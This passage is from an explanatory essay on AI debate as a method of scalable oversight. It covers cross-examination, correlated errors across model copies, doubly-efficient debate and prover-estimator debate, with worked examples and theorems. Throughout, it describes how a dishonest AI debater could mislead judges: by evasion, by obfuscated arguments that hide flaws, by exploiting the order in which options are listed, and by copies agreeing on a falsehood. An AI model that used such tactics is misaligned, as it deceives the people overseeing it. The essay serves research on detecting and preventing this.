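Barnes and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy could still beat cross-examination, probably by mixing evasion and inconsistency. For example, a copy might say that a claim is wrongly framed and is neither true nor false. They reply that a debater has to make specific claims to make progress. If a copy refuses to say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote the refusal as soon as the debater relies on that claim.

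The opponent also has to ask questions that are hard to evade. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems playing fictional people stay consistent, instructs its questioner to press for checkable details. If the character claims to have a job, the questioner should eventually ask for the company, the manager's name and the commuting route. It also tells the questioner to treat hedging and vagueness as signs of fabrication. This is reasonable for a character with an invented life, but a debate judge who did the same would penalise honest debaters for admitting uncertainty.

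Writing revealing questions was also difficult for earlier language models. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a model's explanation into yes-or-no follow-up questions. In one example, a model was asked who was giving at a charity dinner where a Jewish guest donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers. The model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items, then chose the Sikh guest. The system asked whether donating items implies giving them. Human raters gave full marks to 45% of the best version's questions, but that version failed to produce a complete question and expected answer 30% of the time. The raters scored only the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how often such questions would change a verdict. Newer models would presumably write better questions.

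The problem is harder when a concept is too large to clarify in the available space. Even the iceberg phrase has more meanings than the two above. It can cover the ice alone or the ice and the air. "Displacement" can mean the volume below the waterline or the effect of the iceberg's weight, and "weight" has two slightly different meanings because the surrounding air also buoys the iceberg up. The iceberg might displace water, air or both. These choices give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible readings, and one short question may settle only one of the choices.

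The honest debater needs to settle only the choices that affect the argument. But if a concept takes several pages to define, two or more readings may still fit every question and answer that the judge has time to read. Barnes and colleagues worked through only cases that a single question could resolve, and hoped that the method would extend to harder ones.

### Copies that agree on something false

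When detectives question two suspects separately, matching stories are some evidence of truth, because a lying suspect may not guess what the other will say. Copies of a language model have the same training, so their answers can match without any communication.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with open-ended tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When rewarded for matching answers, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for different answers, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models often coordinate as well as people or better. However, longer reasoning didn't help one model coordinate, and it often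 wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

If copies tend to pick the first option, a dishonest debater can list a damaging reading of an honest claim first during cross-examination and collect several answers that seem to confirm it. Asking the question twice, with the order of the options reversed, would be a simple safeguard.

Copies can also agree because they share a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 50 answers to each of many difficult questions. On some graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of these questions. A smaller model in the same family gave less consistent answers but was right slightly more often. A preliminary check on three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence in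 the most capable one.

Larger models may not solve this. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. In two model families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A detection method based on variation between answers did no better than chance on the self-consistent errors.

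One possible remedy is to question a different model as well. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made self-consistent errors, a second model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

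Cross-examination still serves its original purpose, which is to pin down what a debater means. Once the dishonest debater has consistently committed to a false claim, the honest debater can attack it. But a judge may treat that consistency as evidence that the claim is true, especially when the honest debater can't find the error or can't explain it briefly.

Training could also be unstable. A debater benefits from being predictable to its own copies and unpredictable to its opponent, but the opponent is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which a team loses if its members make different moves. If everyone always plays rock, a team can win by switching to paper. If everyone chooses at random, teammates match only a third of the time. They think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies is stable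 against a change by one side.

### What "better" means in the mere addition argument

The mere addition argument uses "better" or "worse" in every premise. An opponent could ask a saved copy of the debater defending it whether "better" means better for someone or better overall.

Suppose the copy says that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The first premise, that A+ is no worse than A, then looks secure, because A+ is worse for nobody. But the second premise, that B is better than A+, becomes harder to defend, because B is better for some people but worse for the better-off, who fall from 100 to 75. B is also worse than A for the original ten, which gives the opponent a reason to resist the conclusion.

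If the copy says "better overall", the second premise becomes more plausible, since the gains outweigh the losses, but the first premise needs a better defence. A+ may be worse overall even though it is worse for nobody, as someone who sets the critical level at 60 would say. To rule this out, the defender needs the further principle that an outcome can't be worse overall unless it is worse for someone. The opponent can then challenge that principle directly.

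So the question exposes a defender who uses one meaning of "better" to support the first premise and another to support the second. It doesn't refute the argument, because a careful defender can use "better overall" throughout and argue for each premise in that sense. A shift in meaning is even harder to expose in Huemer's version. Its first step makes the original million people slightly better off and is worse for nobody. Only the second step clearly needs "better" to mean "better overall", because those million people lose 98 each while the other 99 million gain 2 each.

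The copy might instead refuse to choose. In the iceberg debate this would be suspicious, but here it could be sincere. Someone who believes that an outcome can be good overall only by being good for someone may reject the question's distinction between the two kinds of good. A judge who doesn't know the philosophical debate may not be able to tell this view from evasion.

Copies of an honest debater may also disagree with each other on moral questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four older models on 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum. Minor edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, within the 4% to 13% disagreement found when models judged the same text repeatedly. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. A dishonest debater could therefore reword a moral question until the honest debater's copies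 contradict each other.

Making models more consistent doesn't necessarily make them better at moral judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for arguments it judged good. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous cases only 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it heard the same conflict from both sides, it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. Cross-examination could expose this bias, because the opponent could give each side's account to a different copy of the debater and quote the two verdicts.

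If a debater's mistaken moral view stays the same in every version of the question, the opponent has no contradiction to quote. A debater who thinks only total welfare matters will always rank B above A, while one who sets the critical level at 60 will always rank A above B. At least one of them is wrong, but the copies of both will answer consistently. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can respond to consistent answers by appealing to how floating objects behave, but here the judge still has to decide whether adding people at a level of 40 makes an outcome worse.

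## Doubly-efficient debate and the checking of one step

The theorems about halving and cross-examination assume that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, so a protocol that an honest debater could win only by trying every possible argument would be useless.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras set two goals. First, the honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem without an opponent. Second, the number of questions that people answer should stay the same however long the argument is. The dishonest debater can use unlimited computing power.

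The main example is a long legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But experts can't read a whole contract each time a model in training drafts one. The aim is to show them only a few sentences, and no more for a 1,000-page contract than for a ten-page one.

The theory represents people as a *judgement oracle*, a source of answers to small questions such as "Is this clause ambiguous?" The debaters predict these answers from what they learned in training, while the judge gets them from real people, so only the judge's questions need human time. After training, the debate runs without people, and users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

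### One step out of many

The simplest protocol starts from a procedure that both debaters and the judge know.

1. A claims that the procedure gives the answer "yes", and writes out every step.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it uses. If the step is correct, A wins. If not, B wins.

Suppose a contract has 5,000 clauses, and the procedure checks each clause for ambiguity and keeps a running total of the ambiguous ones. A reports a total of zero. If clause 3,127 is ambiguous, B points to it, and the judge reads only that clause. If A admits that the clause is ambiguous but leaves it out of the total, B points to the faulty addition.

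The protocol has *completeness*, meaning an honest debater can successfully defend a correct claim. If A followed the procedure, any step B picks will pass the check. The protocol also has *soundness*, meaning an honest debater can defeat a wrong claim. If the total is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by running the procedure and comparing results. Extra computing power doesn't help a dishonest A, because A still has to write down the wrong step.

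The judge can skip the rest of the transcript because separate copies of a debater can supply the relevant entries. Without such copies, the debaters would have to use halving, and the judge would read about 20 full descriptions of the program's memory for a million-step computation.

This removes much of the advantage of a short case, since the judge reads no more of a 5,000-step argument than of a 50-step one. It also makes it harder for a dishonest debater to defeat a sound argument. In the bridge example, casting doubt on step 31 is no longer enough, because the judge checks whether that step misreads the table.

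That only helps if the check gives the right answer. The theorem assumes the oracle's answers are correct, so if people consistently accept a false step, an argument that relies on it counts as correct. In another version of the protocol, A also chooses the argument and could look for one that relies on such a step. In their slides, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list questions that human judges "systematically get wrong" as a problem for future work.

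### When people disagree

Reasonable people may disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous. The second protocol therefore represents each judgement as the probability that a randomly selected person would say yes. Each step goes as follows.

1. A states the probability of a "yes" at this step, given the steps so far.
2. A copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number.
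3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the answer at this step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. B either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute A's probability.

If B stops the debate, the judge asks a sample of people the question at that step. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the probability A stated, and loses otherwise. If B never stops the debate, the answer at the last step is the verdict.

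For example, suppose A states a probability of 75%, and the copies name 0.62 and 0.81. These add up to 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes". The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can steer it alone, whereas Alice could when halving was applied to a program with random steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that the honest debater wins at least 60% of these debates, whatever the other debater does. If the debate were repeated 101 times, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof that the protocol works, with slightly different constants.

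### How sensitive the verdict can be

B can't catch every small error in A's probabilities. If A skews each probability slightly in its own favour, the errors could add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore requires a procedure whose verdict doesn't change much when the individual judgements change slightly.

The *Lipschitz constant*, K, measures this sensitivity. If each judgement's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a "yes" verdict must change by less than K × δ. When K = 2, for example, errors of up to 1 percentage point in the judgements' probabilities change the probability of a "yes" verdict by less than 2 points.

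Averages are fairly insensitive to small changes in how likely each person is to give a particular answer. If 100 people answer a question and each becomes 1 point more likely to say yes, the expected share of yes answers rises by 1 point. But if the result depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, and everyone was certain to say no, the same change raises the chance of an odd number from 0 to about 43%.

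An argument that needs every step to hold is also sensitive. If people are almost certain of each of the fifty steps in the bridge argument, K is about 50.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the existing studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A carries out the plan and writes down its reasons. Suppose A drops a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks human raters whether the study has a clear flaw, and A wins if close to 75% of them say it does.

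How close the share must be, and so how many people the judge has to ask, depends on K. The published protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge collect r = 192 × d² × log 100 opinions. For K = 1, d is 150, and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The logarithm must be natural, because the proof allows a 2% chance that the judge's estimate is too far off, and the formula gives exactly 2% with natural logarithms. Hoeffding's inequality, which is sharper, would reduce the number to about 3.3 million, which is still enormous for one disputed step.

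The number is so large because the judge must detect very small differences. A loses if its stated probability differs from the share in the sample by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600 when K = 1. In the caffeine example, the share who see a flaw would have to be between about 74.8% and 75.2% for A to avoid losing. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and halving that margin takes four times as many people.

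| K | Largest difference allowed, in percentage points | Opinions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 0.017 | 2 billion |
| 50 | 0.0033 | 50 billion |

The number of opinions is "constant" in that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument when K is fixed. But K often grows with length. When every step must hold, K is roughly the number of steps, and the second protocol saves human judgements only if K is well below the square root of that number. It therefore saves no judgements on a long chain of steps that people are slightly unsure about, though the simple protocol still suits a long chain if people are certain about each step.

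The honest debater's workload also has a large constant factor. In the proof, the debater estimates each probability by simulating human answers, which takes about 80 million simulated answers per step for K = 1 and a million steps. A model that could state the probability directly would avoid most of this work.

### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge needs to read when every step has a definite answer. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. It represents the problem as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two bits into one.

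Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, since 2^20 is just over a million. The judge then reads the gate's output and its two inputs, which brings the total to 23 bits. In general, log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits are enough, so a billion gates need about 33.

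No protocol can do much better. If the answer to a problem depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and choosing them at random hardly lowers that number. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that around 20 queries are enough for such an input, however complex the problem, but the number they prove sufficient depends on the circuit, and is 43 for a circuit of a trillion gates.

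These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows the circuit, and that each check has one certain answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values. The 23 bits are not an improvement on the 20 million opinions, because the judge reads the bits to check an exact calculation and collects the opinions to measure how people divide on a question.

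### Doing without an opponent

Debate also assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say this may be unrealistic and study protocols in which a single AI system has to convince the judge.

Computer scientists have long known how a weak computer can check the work of a powerful, untrusted one. But these methods need an exact mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. A protocol with only one system can't work for every procedure that consults an oracle. If the verdict depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, and there is no opponent to point out a wrong one, the judge has to check them all.

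Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the procedure is *robust*, meaning its verdict stays the same even if a small share of the answers is wrong. If that share is 1%, one of their protocols works as follows.

1. The system writes down all the questions and answers, and sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of them so that it can't change them later.
2. It proves, using a known cryptographic method, that these answers lead to the verdict it claims.
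3. The judge picks 200 of the answers at random and checks them with people.

If the verdict is wrong, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong, and the judge will find at least one of them about 87% of the time. Asking several people each question can help provide robustness to human mistakes.

The alternative is to assume that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so a single check at a random point is nearly always enough. Programmers can convert a database into this form, but there is no obvious reason for human judgements to fit it. Under either assumption, the judge also needs a description of the procedure.

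*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the robustness assumption but replaces the cryptography. Before each question, the judge returns the AI system to a saved state, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. This is close to questioning separate copies, but it fails if the system can store notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

They measured how much work checking takes, using a digit-recognising program like the judge in Irving and colleagues' pixel experiment. The procedure gave this program up to 67 million random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote of its answers on whether the image showed a particular digit. Checking the result took only about 76 of those answers. However, a majority vote is unusually robust, and in a typical case about 30% of the answers could change without affecting the result. If only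 1% could change, the same certainty would take about 2,800 answers. The reported runs used an honest system, so they don't show how often checking catches a dishonest one.

Debate and these protocols therefore suit different arguments. In the bridge example, one wrong step ruins the conclusion, so a truthful opponent who can point to it is very valuable. In a survey of thousands of judgements, a few mistakes don't matter, and the judge can check some of the judgements at random without trusting either system.

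### Writing every step down

All the theorems about doubly-efficient debate require A to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this limits the protocols to problems a person could settle by reading the complete argument. The protocols reduce how much of that argument anyone has to read.

Powerful AI systems may reach correct conclusions without such an argument. Suppose a system judges a position in Go to be winning because of patterns it learned from millions of games. It could write out every multiplication in its network, and a person could check any of them. That would show that the network had run correctly, but not that the position was winning. A physicist's hunch has the same problem unless the physicist can turn it into an argument.

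If the rules instead let A rely on reasoning too long to write out, B may be unable to find the mistake, and obfuscated arguments become possible again. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether a rule could allow some reasoning that isn't fully written out and still give the honest debater an efficient way to win.

People also have a narrower role than in ordinary debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in protocols of this kind "the verifier is an efficient algorithm" that needs only a few human judgements. The person who decides whether clause 3,127 is ambiguous may never learn what the contract is for. This protects the verdict from eloquent speeches, but the verdict then depends on the right rules for combining the answers.

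### Who chooses the moral procedure

The mere addition argument has only three premises, so a judge can easily check them all, and the protocols save almost no work. The harder problem is that the protocols need a procedure for turning answers to small questions into a verdict. The caffeine researcher supplied one, but the mere addition argument has several candidate procedures that give different verdicts.

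Suppose 80% of people accept each of the three premises when asked about it separately, and 80% also say that B is worse than A.

| Procedure | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Accept what follows from premises that most people accept | B is not worse than A |
| Accept most people's direct comparison of A and B | B is worse than A |
| Ask a different random person about each premise, and accept the conclusion if all three say yes | Accepts the conclusion 51% of the time |
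| Ask people for a critical level, take the median, and compare totals above it | B is better if the level is below 50, A if it is above 50 |

The theorem can apply to the first two procedures, and the honest debater would then win with opposite conclusions. The proof is still sound, because "correct" means only what the procedure gives when people answer the questions. The theorem does not cover the third procedure in this case, because it requires the chance of a "yes" to be above two-thirds or below one-third.

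Majority votes also become very sensitive when opinion is almost evenly split. If 51% of people accept a premise, a shift of just over 1 point reverses the majority. For a very large panel, K is then about 100, and the published formula gives roughly 200 billion opinions. People are presumably divided on many of the moral questions they want to debate.

The developers could choose the procedure, but they would then decide much of the moral question before the debate began. Leaving the choice to experts would not avoid this. The 29 signatories who hold that an adequate theory may imply the Repugnant Conclusion would probably reject a procedure that lets direct reactions overrule the premises, while someone who shares Parfit's view might insist on it.

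A could also propose the procedure. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras allow this in the caffeine example, where A can write the research plan, justify it and then carry it out. People would check whether each part of the justification was clearly correct. But someone still has to decide what counts as a justification, and a debate about that would need its own procedure.

The difficulty also arises outside ethics. A commenter on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a forum post about the company's research, imagines an inventor who claims to have built a perpetual-motion machine. When someone proposes to test the claim by sampling machines, the inventor points to the sun, which has never been seen to stop. The commenter objects that such sampling depends on a conceptual framework "that isn't agreed on".

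Researchers can often reduce such disagreements by fixing the rules before they see the results. People who disagree about caffeine may still agree in advance to count only randomised trials. This is harder with the mere addition argument, because many people judge a moral procedure partly by its conclusions. Someone who is certain that Z is worse than A will treat a conclusion in favour of Z as evidence against the procedure that produced it, and it isn't clear that this is a mistake.

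A more modest use would be to debate what each procedure implies and publish the verdicts side by side. If B were judged worse by direct comparison but not by reasoning from the premises, readers would at least know that their answer depends on how much they trust their reaction to the final outcome.

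## Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making one debater write out every step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras return to recursion, so most of the argument can stay unwritten, but give the two debaters different roles. The *prover* answers the question and splits its claim into sub-claims. The *estimator* gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

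An honest estimator only needs a reasonable idea of where a flaw might be, whereas the honest debater in the earlier recursive protocols had to know where it was. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras compare this to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a tangled program may still know which parts are likely to contain one, and can ask for those parts to be tested.

### One round and its rewards

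Suppose the question is whether traffic in a town centre fell after a bypass opened, and the correct answer is yes. The prover answers yes, but the estimator puts the chance of "yes" at 30%, which is much too low. The first round then goes as follows.

1. The prover says whether the current estimate is too high, too low or about right. Here it says that 30% is too low.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims, using a rule for combining them that everyone accepts. Here each of five sub-claims says that traffic fell at a particular junction, and the majority decides.
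3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. It can therefore say that two of them are likely to be false together.
4. A simple program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the earlier estimate. If the result differs in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
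5. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator gives each junction an independent 90% chance of a fall, the chance of a fall at three or more of the five is about 99%. That is 69 percentage points above the earlier 30%, so the prover gains 0.69 times the stake for that round.

The stakes rise each round by a factor of ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. For ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, the stakes are as follows:

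| Stage | Stake |
|---|---|
| Opening: how far the estimator agrees with the prover's answer | 1/64 |
| First split | 1/16 |
| Second split | 1/4 |
| Judge's answer | 1 |

So the prover gains about 0.043 from the first split. It also earns an average of 0.30 × 1/64 at the opening, because the estimator gave the prover's answer a 30% chance.

The estimator could avoid the loss on the first split by keeping its junction estimates consistent with its original 30%. It could say there is a 70% chance that traffic failed to fall at three of the five junctions, without saying which three. Each junction then has a 58% chance of having seen a fall, and the chance that traffic fell at all five is still 30%. But now all five estimates are too low. The prover picks a junction, says that 58% is too low, and splits the claim into five days of traffic recordings. The estimator can respond the same way,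 which puts each day at about 75%.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimate. The prover picks one day and says 75% is too low. As in cross-examination, a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence. The judge finds that traffic did fall that day. The prover gains the 25-point difference between 75% and 100% at the full stake, or about 0.25. If the estimator had said 100% throughout, the prover would have earned only 1/64, or about 0.016.

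### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Now suppose the correct answer is no, but the prover answers yes. It offers ten sub-claims that must all be true for its answer to be right. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which.

An honest estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. It then says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If the sub-claims were independent, the 90% chances would imply a 35% chance that all ten are true, and the prover could gain from the contradiction with the 0% estimate.

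The prover now has to challenge one of the estimates. Suppose it picks a sub-claim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and the prover gains 0.10. The other time it is false and the prover loses 0.90. The average is

0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also gives an average of zero.

The prover can instead hide the flaw again by splitting the chosen sub-claim into ten parts. The sub-claim has a 10% chance of containing the flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of the parts, so each part has a 1% chance of being false. The estimator gives each part a 99% probability of being true, which is consistent with its earlier 90% for the whole sub-claim.

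| Splits before the judge checks | Chance that the chosen sub-claim is false | Result of saying "too low" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Gains 0.10 in 90 debates out of 100, loses 0.90 in 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | Gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, loses 0.99 in 1 | 0 |

Under ordinary recursion, the honest debater would have to guess the faulty branch correctly twice, so the dishonest debater would win 99 out of 100 of these debates. In prover-estimator debate, the prover is still right 99 times out of 100, but it receives almost no reward for each success.

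The estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. Otherwise, a prover that planted the flaw could choose the false sub-claim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.90 for exposing its own mistake. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the method, a reader raised the case of a prover that knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should have access to the prover's reasoning or context. He agreed that a much stronger prover could make arguments the estimator can't defend against.

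### What stability requires

The estimator can also use small probabilities dishonestly by spreading a large error over many sub-claims. The protocol limits this by requiring arguments for true claims to be stable.

Let z be the list of correct answers to the q sub-claims, and let M(z) be the conclusion that follows from them. Replace z with a random list z′ in which each answer has a probability of at most ε of differing from the correct one. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε above zero and every way of choosing z′ within that limit,

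P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

If each sub-claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. This bound has to hold at every split the debate might reach, even if the errors are linked in the most damaging way. An argument that needs all of its ten sub-claims has ρ = 10, because the errors can occur at separate times, so that their 1% chances add up to 10%. A majority vote in which two-thirds of the sub-claims are true has ρ = 4.

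Stability makes the rising stakes work. Suppose ρ = 4 and the estimator starts 64 points too low on a true claim. To stay consistent, it must be at least 16 points off on some sub-claim, and the prover picks that one. After the next split it must be at least 4 points off, and it then loses at least 0.04 when the judge answers. It gained only 0.64 × 1/64 = 0.01 from its false opening estimate. The error can shrink fourfold at each split, but the stake also rises fourfold, so the estimator can't gain by spreading the error more thinly.

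### The 2026 correction

The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a revised version in July 2026 with a new definition of stability.

The original condition, *(ε, ρ)-stability*, concerned errors of a particular size, ε. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained it with an argument in which someone who gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true should give the main claim, say, 95%. Doubt was supposed to shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim, as it does when several independent witnesses agree.

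But an estimator that can link the sub-claims, rather than treating them as independent, can assign a 90% chance to all of them being true and a 10% chance to all of them being false. The main claim then also has a 90% chance of being true, however many sub-claims support it. The revised definition counts linked errors of this kind, covers errors of every size, and lets doubt grow by up to a factor of ρ at each split. The stakes in the reward scheme now rise by a factor of ρ per round, whereas the original version needed a factor of at least 1/ε.

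Beth Barnes pointed out that the 2025 version excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The revision's new definition allows such an argument if the organisers set ρ high enough, but the honest prover's guaranteed payoff falls as ρ rises.

### The two guarantees

The completeness theorem says that an honest prover can earn an average payoff of at least

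1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of rounds of splitting. The argument must be ρ-stable, and the prover must know the correct answer to every sub-claim that could come up. Its strategy is simply to report each error in the right direction and then pick the sub-claim with the largest error. This works against any estimator, however much computing power it has.

The soundness theorem concerns a prover that may be wrong or dishonest. For any such prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

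(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation. If the prover answers every question wrongly, only η is left.

The proof builds the estimator in steps, starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. If a test that uses only the prover's abilities can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to remove the difference, then checks again for such a test. After a limited number of adjustments no such test remains, so the prover can't find an error that benefits it on average.

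Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the correct answers. It shows that a suitable estimator exists and how large it needs to be, but training would have to find it by other means. In the comments on the 2025 account, the researcher Jacob Pfau asked whether Barnes's concern was that merely showing that an estimator exists is too weak a result to matter in practice.

The size of the estimator grows in proportion to

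q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term comes from having to give a probability to every combination of answers, of which there are 1,024 for ten sub-claims. With five sub-claims, 2^(3q) is 32,768. With ten it is about 1.07 billion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore treat q as a small fixed number, and the estimator's effort is "comparable" to the prover's only in that sense. A trained model might produce good estimates much more cheaply than this construction does, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

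### A payoff of 1/4,096

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is

1/4^6 = 1/4,096 ≈ 0.00024.

The judge's answer in the same debate can be worth up to 1 point to either side. If both debaters are honest, the prover earns exactly 1/4,096 each time, which is a small but clear signal. Early in training, though, the estimates will often be wrong, and the large stakes in later rounds will produce large random gains and losses.

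If the payoffs varied as much as they would in a coin toss for 1 point, it would take 4,096², or about 17 million, debates for the typical error in the average to shrink to the size of the signal. If they varied a tenth as much, it would take about 168,000. Multiplying every reward by 4,096 wouldn't help, because the noise would grow by the same factor. Shorter debates would help a great deal. With two splits instead of five, the payoff is 1/64, and about 4,096 debates would be enough even with coin-toss noise.

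The signal is still stronger than under ordinary recursion with a hidden flaw. With ten sub-claims per round and five rounds, an opponent who guesses finds the flaw, on average, once in 100,000 debates. A guaranteed payoff of 1/4,096 is about 24 times as large.

A second theorem shows how precise the training would have to be. It covers a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other adapts to it. Here the prover goes first, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if both debaters come within about 2.4 millionths of a point of their best possible payoffs, and the conditions on stability and on the prover's knowledge each hold for all but about one question in 410,000.

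With this theorem's margin η and ten sub-claims per round, the formula for the estimator's size gives about 4.5 × 10^22 for each bit of the question, before any constant factor. Theorists call this efficient because the size grows polynomially with the length of the question if q is fixed, but an estimator that large is far too large to train in practice. A real system may need much less than the proofs require, but the theorems alone give a developer little reason to expect deep debates to succeed.

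### True claims can lose without stability

The completeness theorem assumes that the argument is stable, but the soundness theorem does not. If an argument is unstable, the prover may earn almost nothing for a true claim, and still can't earn much on average for false ones.

Suppose a true claim rests on ten sub-claims that must all hold, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for five rounds, with the stakes still set for ρ = 4. A dishonest estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance and pretends there is one hidden flaw. It gives the sub-claims 90% in the first round, then 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999% in the next four. Every comparison is consistent. When the judge finally confirms a sub-claim, the prover gains only 0.00001, even though it was right about everything.

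An honest estimator would give exactly the same estimates if the argument had a hidden flaw, so the protocol can't distinguish a long, delicate and correct argument from an obfuscated one. A prover earns almost nothing for either, which means the dishonest prover no longer profits, but the honest prover loses nearly all of its reward.

Developers can see this kind of failure, which makes it useful for a safety method. If the estimator is good enough and η is negligible, an average payoff of half of 1/4,096 means that the prover answered at least half of the questions correctly. If the payoff is near zero, developers know not to trust the answers, but they can't tell from the payoff whether the prover was lying, didn't know the answer, or had only an unstable argument for it.

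Barnes praised the theory but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She saw the original problem as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and said it was always possible to be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a protocol that recognises when the debaters could easily find the faulty branch if there were one. They could do this in a standard primality proof, but not in the claims about RSA-2048's factors. Irving agreed with her assessment.

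Developers could try to make an unstable argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote. If three pieces of evidence are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three come from the same source, the majority may be right only 90% of the time. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and wrongly assuming it can make a false conclusion look well supported. So although soundness doesn't depend on stability, using votes to create stability makes safety depend on the evidence being independent.

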